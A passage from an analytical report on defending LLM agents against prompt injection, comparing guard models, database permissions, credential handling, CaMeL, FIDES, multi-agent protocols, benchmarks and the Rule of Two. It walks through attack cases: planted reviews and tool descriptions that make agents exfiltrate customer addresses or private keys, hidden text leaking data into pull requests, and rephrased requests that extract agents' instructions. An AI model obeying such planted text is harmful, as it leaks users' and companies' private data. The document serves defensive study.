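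Only the guard model stopped the attack that made the chatbot falsely claim there were no jobs. Database rules don't prevent this attack, because the chatbot runs a legitimate query and reads postings it is allowed to read before giving the wrong answer. But the guard is also the least certain defence, since it is a language model reading the attacker's text.

The guard's accuracy depended heavily on what the researchers showed it. Given only the returned rows, a GPT-3.5 guard caught 55% of 60 planted attacks. It caught 88% when it was also given the user's question, and all 60 when the researchers had it write out its reasoning first. The same changes made a GPT-4 guard slightly worse, from 98% to 93%. In a larger test with GPT-3.5 and a small specialised detector, the guard caught 99.55% of 1,120 attacks, missing about five. Most of these attacks were rewritten versions of texts by the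 two analysts, and nobody had revised them to fool the guard. The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but a guard that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless results would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

The conference version replaced database permissions with a filter that inspects each query and allows only reads. Pedro and colleagues explained that permissions belong in the database, whereas they wanted defences that a framework could include. The filter can protect developers who never think about their database account, but it is weaker than the account's own permissions because it has to recognise every harmful query from its text. In PostgreSQL, for example, a query that looks like a read can call a function that changes data.

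### One request, two database accounts

Suppose the furniture shop opens its assistant to its 20,000 customers and lets the model write its own queries. The assistant can also send email. An attacker posts a product review containing instructions to request every customer's name and address and send the results to an outside mailbox. The model follows these instructions in 60% of the conversations where it reads the review.

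If the assistant's account can read every row, one successful attack is enough to expose the whole table. At a 60% success rate per conversation, an attacker has about a 99% chance of obtaining all 20,000 addresses within five conversations (1 − 0.4⁵, assuming the conversations are independent).

Now suppose row-level security limits each conversation to the current customer's rows. The model writes the same query just as often, but the database returns only one row. If the assistant reads the review in conversations with 500 customers, the attacker receives about 300 addresses.

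| | Account that reads every row | Account limited to the current customer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with a harmful query | 60% | 60% |
| Rows returned by each harmful query | 20,000 | 1 |
| Loss if the attacker types the request | All 20,000 addresses | None, only the attacker's own address |
| Loss after 500 conversations with the planted review | All 20,000 addresses | About 300 addresses |

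The restriction stops a direct attacker completely but only slows an indirect one, who uses each victim's access in turn. To protect the other 300 customers, the shop would have to stop the assistant from emailing strangers or from reading untrusted reviews.

The restriction can fail if the developer sets it up carelessly. A website usually connects to its database through one login for all customers, so the application has to identify the customer for each query. Some developers do this by putting the customer's number in a connection setting that any query can change. That works when the developer writes all the queries, but if a model writes them, an attacker may be able to get it to change the number first. A separate database login for each customer avoids this, as long as the model's queries can't switch logins, but it is more work to manage. PostgreSQL also exempts administrators from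 row-level rules, so the rules wouldn't apply to the sample chatbot's "postgres" account.

The example is harder if the user is a clerk who may need to help any customer, because "the current user's rows" would then mean all 20,000. The shop could limit each conversation to the order under discussion, or go back to fixed queries and accept a less flexible assistant.

### How credentials come within an agent's reach

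In the job site attacks, the database password stayed in the application's code and never reached the model, so the attackers could use the agent's access only while they could steer the agent. An attacker who steals the credential itself can use it from another computer, after the conversation has ended, and without the agent's tools. Limits on those tools then no longer help, although limits on the stolen account still do.

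Coding agents are especially exposed because they often run under the developer's account and can open any file the developer can, including private keys for logging in to servers. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) describes an attack that uses a tool's description to instruct the agent to read a private key file and pass the contents to a logging tool, supposedly to check a connection. The poisoned tool's code can be harmless, so a developer who reviews only the code can miss the attack.

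Passwords also reach agents through environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts. Developers use them to keep passwords out of source code. But a program normally passes its environment variables on to any program it starts. If an agent launches a code runner on the same machine, the runner may receive the password for the company's payment service even though it only needs to draw a chart. To prevent this, the developer has to remove the variables before the runner starts, or run the code somewhere that never had them.

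Code running on a cloud server may also be able to get the machine's access token, as in one of Unit 42's attacks. The token may allow far more than the agent's task requires, because its permissions are granted to the machine and other programs there may need them.

An agent can also act through a person's account. Defra, the UK's environment department, explained how this works for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and tracking work, in guidance it has since replaced. When a developer asks an assistant to find certain bugs, the assistant picks a suitable tool from a small program on the developer's computer. The program signs in to Azure DevOps with credentials already stored on the computer, fetches the data and returns it to the assistant, so the model never needs to see the credentials. Hiding them from the model is a good precaution, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent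 from using them through the program.

### Two coding agents in 2026

The two routes to harm, copying a secret and borrowing somebody's access, both appeared in coding products in the summer of 2026.

In June, Microsoft (2026) described a weakness in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside automated jobs on GitHub. Teams use these jobs to build, test and release software, so the jobs often contain passwords and keys for publishing it. Microsoft's researchers found that the agent could expose these secrets when it processed untrusted content such as issues (bug reports), which almost anyone can file on a public project.

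The Azure DevOps finding became public in July. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported that hidden text could lead a coding agent to read sensitive data with a developer's permissions and then post it to the attacker's pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The attacker needed no outside server, and a network rule blocking unknown addresses would not have helped, because the data never left the service the agent was supposed to use.

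The cases need different repairs. In the GitHub case, the danger comes from giving one job both a secret and a stranger's text. Maintainers can avoid this by keeping publishing keys out of the job that reads issues and releasing software from a separate job. Anthropic, as the supplier, can restrict which files and settings the agent's tools may read, which would also protect maintainers who never reorganised their jobs. Microsoft made a similar repair when it added path checks to Semantic Kernel. Maintainers also have to replace any secret that may already have leaked.

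Replacing passwords would achieve little in the Azure DevOps case, since the attacker used the developer's access without stealing it. A company could give the agent its own account, limited to the project under review. An attacker could then expose only what that project contained. This would be less convenient, because developers often want an assistant that can search everything they have access to. A company unwilling to lose that could have the agent ask before it posts material from one project in another, but this relies on a busy developer reading the request before approving it.

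## Whether defences belong in the framework or the application

A coding agent that asks for approval before posting needs code that pauses an action until someone responds, and a rule for which actions to pause. A framework's maintainers could write the code once, since it would be much the same in any product, but the rule depends on what the company using the agent considers private and whom it trusts, which the maintainers can't know.

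### What each side can fix

The main argument for putting defences in the framework is that one fix or safe default can protect many products, as with Semantic Kernel. Some defences are also hard to build anywhere else. For example, software that tracks which text came from an untrusted source has to handle every tool result and every call to the model, and in most agents these pass through the framework's code.

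People who favour putting defences in the application reply that a framework ships before anyone has decided what the product is for, so its code can't settle whether a clerk in one branch may see another branch's orders, or whether a £2,000 refund needs a manager's approval when a £20 one doesn't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

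Application builders can also fix many problems without changing the framework. Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, built a program that scans an application's code before release for ways private data could leak and patches the riskiest ones, for instance by restricting what a tool accepts. In five existing applications built on CrewAI and LangGraph, the patches stopped every leak from basic attacks and 91% of leaks from a harsher set. However, the program also generated the attacks used to test its patches, so a determined outsider might succeed more often.

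### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to keep an agent safe even when an injection manipulates a model. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. For example, a clerk at the furniture shop might ask the assistant to find the new delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to the customer.

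1. A planning model reads the clerk's request, which counts as trusted, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call and in what order. The planning model never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. The program passes the email to a second, isolated model that has no tools. This model picks out the date, and the interpreter stores the date with tags that record where it came from.
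4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags and either allows the call or refuses it.

If the supplier's email also contains an instruction to collect other customers' addresses, only the isolated model reads it. That model might return a wrong date, but it can't add a database query to a program that already exists.

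CaMeL needs tags because the attacker can still influence what goes into the planned actions. If the clerk had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gave, planted text could have made the program send the reply to the attacker. A policy can block private information from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted source. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such designs, gives an example in which the isolated model copies confidential notes into a reply and the program sends it. Adding CaMeL-style tags prevents that leak.

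The same analysis describes a leak that tags miss if they follow data but ignore the program's branches. Suppose the program takes one action if the isolated model answers yes and another if it answers no. An attacker can plant text that makes the answer depend on a secret in the notes, then work out the secret from the action. Each run reveals only one yes or no, but that could be enough to show whether a patient has a disease.

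*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as other agents. But CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, so *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, leaves it out of some of its tests. A framework could supply CaMeL's interpreter, but not the policies specific to an application, such as who may receive a supplier's price list.

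CaMeL's policies also check only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the whole program before it runs. A company could then require an approval before any command that disconnects a computer from the network. If the approval is missing, the planning model can try to repair the program before the agent starts, rather than when the job is half done.

### How FIDES labels data

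Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is less rigid. It lets the model keep choosing its next step as results come in, but gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.

When the software combines data, it keeps the stricter label. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted. If A, B and C may read the first document and B, C and D may read the second, the people who may read the summary are

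{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and information may go only to people its label permits.

On their own, these rules would severely limit many assistants, because once an agent had read one email from a stranger, everything it decided afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results, such as the email, in named variables and gives the model only the names. The model can pass a variable to a tool, or have an isolated model extract something from it, without reading the contents itself.

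Sometimes the agent has to know what an email contains before it can decide what to do. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The isolated model can answer yes or no, and the planning model may read that answer because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. An attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar, but could not turn the task into a bank transfer.

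### What the protection cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent that showed the model every tool result, both with and without policies. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it. The averages weight the four groups equally.

| Task group | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
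|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under policy checks. But it completed 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent, which is the relevant comparison for a company with no protection yet. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, the lead over the basic agent rose to 16 points. Some failures were deliberate, because the policies forbid the agent from reading a file and following the instructions in it, as several banking tasks ask it to do.

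The researchers arrived at the zeros by reviewing the results themselves. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but they judged that none were real. For all the agents, they didn't count an attack as successful if a policy had blocked the call or if the policies allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. So the zeros mean that no attack broke the policies, but an attacker might still achieve something the policies permit.

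Without policies, FIDES let 21 attacks through, compared with 152 for the basic agent. Hiding untrusted text stopped most of the attacks, and a framework can do that for every application. The policies stopped the rest. They were general enough to ship with a framework, but somebody has to decide which tools each policy covers.

Somebody also has to label the data as trusted or untrusted, which is harder in a real application than it was in the test. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, but a developer doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write. If the developer marks customers' emails as untrusted but the notes field in the order database as trusted, text planted in the notes could still lead to a refund.

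### When agents pass data to one another

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, that was asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the applicants' database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The database agent and the orchestrator handled that text as data and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request, including the planted text, as its user's instructions, and its planning model added the email to the outside address.

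Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that the problem is general. An agent that reads untrusted data can pass it to an agent below it inside an instruction. If there is no agent below, it can return the data to the agent above, which may include it in the next instruction. Any system with more than one agent therefore has this weakness, provided the agents are flexible enough to carry out such requests.

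The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is a strong candidate for a framework feature because the protection works only if the sending and receiving agents follow the same protocol.

To test it, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on an unprotected GPT-4.1 but never on an unprotected GPT-5.5, so CaMeL made no measurable difference to the newer model. A company using GPT-5.5 would gain protection only against attacks not yet in the benchmark. That may still be worthwhile, since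 participants in Gray Swan's competition successfully attacked every model they faced.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, the researchers found that using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The tests did not include policies on where data could go, and such policies might have blocked more tasks. Most failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

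### Tasks that change along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that an agent can't plan fully in advance. The tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average. In each one, the agent has to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. By the researchers' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan.

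They tested ten defences against 560 attack cases. The table shows seven of them, with GPT-4o as the model.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model treats it with care | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter that discards suspicious tool results | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
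| ProtectAI | Filter that looks for instructions in tool results | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that the request doesn't seem to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Changes the agent's tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks each change to the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

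CaMeL's perfect security score is worthless here because the agent did nothing useful. Tool Filter failed in a similar way because it started by removing tools that the agent later needed. DRIFT stopped nearly all the attacks and kept more than half of the unprotected agent's performance, which is perhaps the best compromise in the table. However, the agent still failed 70% of the time with DRIFT, which few companies would accept.

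Li and colleagues designed every task to require a change of plan, so CaMeL's score on them is close to a worst case, while its AgentDojo score is close to a best case. A company could estimate how much CaMeL would limit its own agent by checking what share of its users' requests need such changes. The share may be tiny for a help desk that looks up orders, but it could be most of the work for a coding agent that investigates bugs. This variation is a good reason for a framework to make CaMeL optional.

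The attack figures are weaker evidence. The researchers used a standard attack text from AgentDojo and chose somewhat older models because newer ones had probably been trained on that text. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask were failing the tasks. An application that let a person approve a change of plan might complete more tasks.

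### FIDES in a released framework

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Microsoft Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) presents it as an experimental, optional feature. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, reads and writes project files, and posts public comments. An attacker files a report designed to make the agent publish a file of passwords.

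The developer has labelled bug reports as untrusted and project files as private. They have limited the comment tool to public information and barred the file-writing tool from running once the agent has read untrusted text. If the agent follows the injected instructions and reads the password file, the framework marks the whole session as private and blocks the comment. The framework tracks the labels and enforces the limits, but the developer made all four decisions about what to label and restrict.

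Developers will sometimes forget to label a tool, and Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of what happens then. Microsoft warns in the May announcement that the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. In its documentation, it gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. The documented default is cautious about injection but permissive about privacy. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads customer records, the framework will treat those records as public, and a rule against posting private data won't stop the agent from posting them.

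FIDES is available only for Python so far, with a .NET version planned. Microsoft suggests that developers who are still prototyping can leave it out if labelling would slow them down, and add it later. A trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything makes this easier. Developers can also have the framework ask a person to approve a forbidden call instead of blocking it.

### Designs that an application builder can choose

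A builder who doesn't want to label data can instead restrict what the agent does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They propose six narrower designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

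| Pattern | How it works | What the application gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests outside the list, and follow-up steps based on results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside material | Changing the plan after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Detailed findings and comparisons between documents |
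| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted text only by reference, and an isolated model reads it | A planner that can respond freely to what the text contains |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models, as in CaMeL | Any step the program didn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that take account of how the user put the question |

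The patterns protect against different things. Planning first stops a poisoned calendar entry from adding a new action, but the entry can still change the text of an email that the user asked for. Context minimisation protects against injections written by the user. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount, the software turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's words, and gives the model only the offers that the search found.

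Beurer-Kellner and colleagues matched the patterns to ten applications. A customer service chatbot suits the action selector, because most customers want one of a few things. For a software engineering agent, they suggest only the dual model. The furniture shop could use an action selector for order tracking and lose very little, but an assistant that negotiates with suppliers by email would hardly work under any of the six patterns. A framework can supply the parts for these designs, but the application's builder should choose between them, because the choice determines which requests the product will refuse.

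### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should do no more than two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and make changes or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, as Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports.

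The furniture shop's assistant has all three properties, so its builder would have to remove one. Without untrustworthy input, the assistant could read the shop's own records but not suppliers' emails, so it could no longer explain why the oak is late. Without private data, it could answer questions about the catalogue but not about anybody's order. If it couldn't act or send messages, it would draft replies for the clerk to send. The shop would probably lose least from the last option, because a clerk is already there, but a shop whose assistant works overnight might choose to remove a different property.

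The rule is easy to apply, and it would have flagged the Azure DevOps agent, which read strangers' text, used a developer's access and posted comments. It is less reliable as proof of safety, because it is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences, although a diagram on Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe". An agent with no private data could still post a fraudulent link in the shop's name. Meta's example is an assistant that reads, searches and answers somebody's email. It needs all three properties to be useful, so for that product the rule amounts to requiring human approval.

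### Filters and stricter instructions

Filters and stricter instructions are easier to add than any of these designs. They make a hijack less likely but don't limit what a hijacked agent can do. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* shows both in use on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build and run agents. The researchers attacked one of Amazon's sample applications, in which a supervising agent directs three specialist agents in managing energy use. They acted as ordinary users and left Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks and its preliminary check on each request turned off. They extracted agents' instructions and details of their tools, and got one agent to file a false support ticket requesting a refund.

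The supervising agent's standard instructions forbade it to disclose its tools or the other agents. The researchers got round this by asking for a general description of what each specialist could do, which gave them enough information to target the next attack. AgentDyn's results for GPT-4o also suggest that prompt-based defences have little effect on task completion but offer weak protection. With spotlighting, the agent completed almost as many tasks as without it, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded.

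Bedrock's filter did better. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself and confirmed with Amazon that the protections blocked the demonstrated attacks when properly configured. But the researchers had developed those attacks on an application without the filter, and testers who can adapt their attacks to a particular filter generally find ways past it.

Amazon had therefore supplied a protection that worked against these attacks, and a customer who left it off would have been exposed. As with CrewAI's documented fallback, the customer would bear some of the blame, and the supplier's share depends on why the protection is optional. Customers need a way to turn filters off because filters block some legitimate work, and on AgentDyn the ProtectAI filter blocked nearly all of it. That doesn't justify having them off by default, because some customers will never notice the setting.

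A filter could have stopped the false refund, but so could the ticket tool, by checking the customer's bill before accepting the claim. That check would have worked however the attacker worded the request.

### Who should own each control

The table lists the main controls and the party best placed to provide each one, which is a judgement based on who has the necessary knowledge and access. The host is whoever runs the servers or cloud account. In a small company, this may be the application's developer.

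| Control | Main responsibility | Shared with | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tool exposure | Framework | Application, which selects the tools for its task | Maintainers decide which built-in functions a model can call, and one mistake reaches many products |
| Argument checks | Framework for file paths, web addresses and data types | Application for business limits, such as the size of a refund | The first kind is the same everywhere, while the second depends on the product |
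| User authorisation | Application | Host, which may handle the login | Only the builder knows which user may see or change which record |
| Database rights | Application | Host, if a separate team runs the database | The builder knows what the agent needs, and the database enforces the limit whatever the model writes |
| Sandboxing | Host | Framework, which should stop if the sandbox is missing, and application, which chooses shared folders and permitted sites | The host controls the machine, its network and its credentials |
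| Approval | Application | Framework, which pauses the action and shows the details | The builder knows which actions are costly or hard to undo |
| Logging | Framework | Application and host, which store the records and check them | Tool calls pass through the framework's code, but somebody has to read the log |
| Resistance to planted text | Model provider | Application, which chooses the model | Training changes how often a model follows such text, and most builders can't retrain it |

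Authorisation and database permissions are the clearest examples of defences that belong in the application. Even if a framework shipped the database defences that Pedro and colleagues tested, the application's developer would still have to decide which rows belong to which customer.

Sandboxing is harder to assign because a framework can weaken it, as CrewAI did. A host can limit the damage by blocking internal addresses at the network level, which works even if the framework's checks fail. But this blocking doesn't distinguish a delivery date from a customer list in a message to a permitted address, so the application or labels on the data have to restrict what is sent.

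Shared duties can fail because each party assumes the other has done its part. If a developer adds a refund tool without an approval rule, a framework could run the tool anyway or refuse until the developer writes a rule. Refusing would annoy people who are only trying out an idea, and some would write a rule that approves everything just to get started. But they would have made that decision themselves, and a reviewer could later find it in the code.
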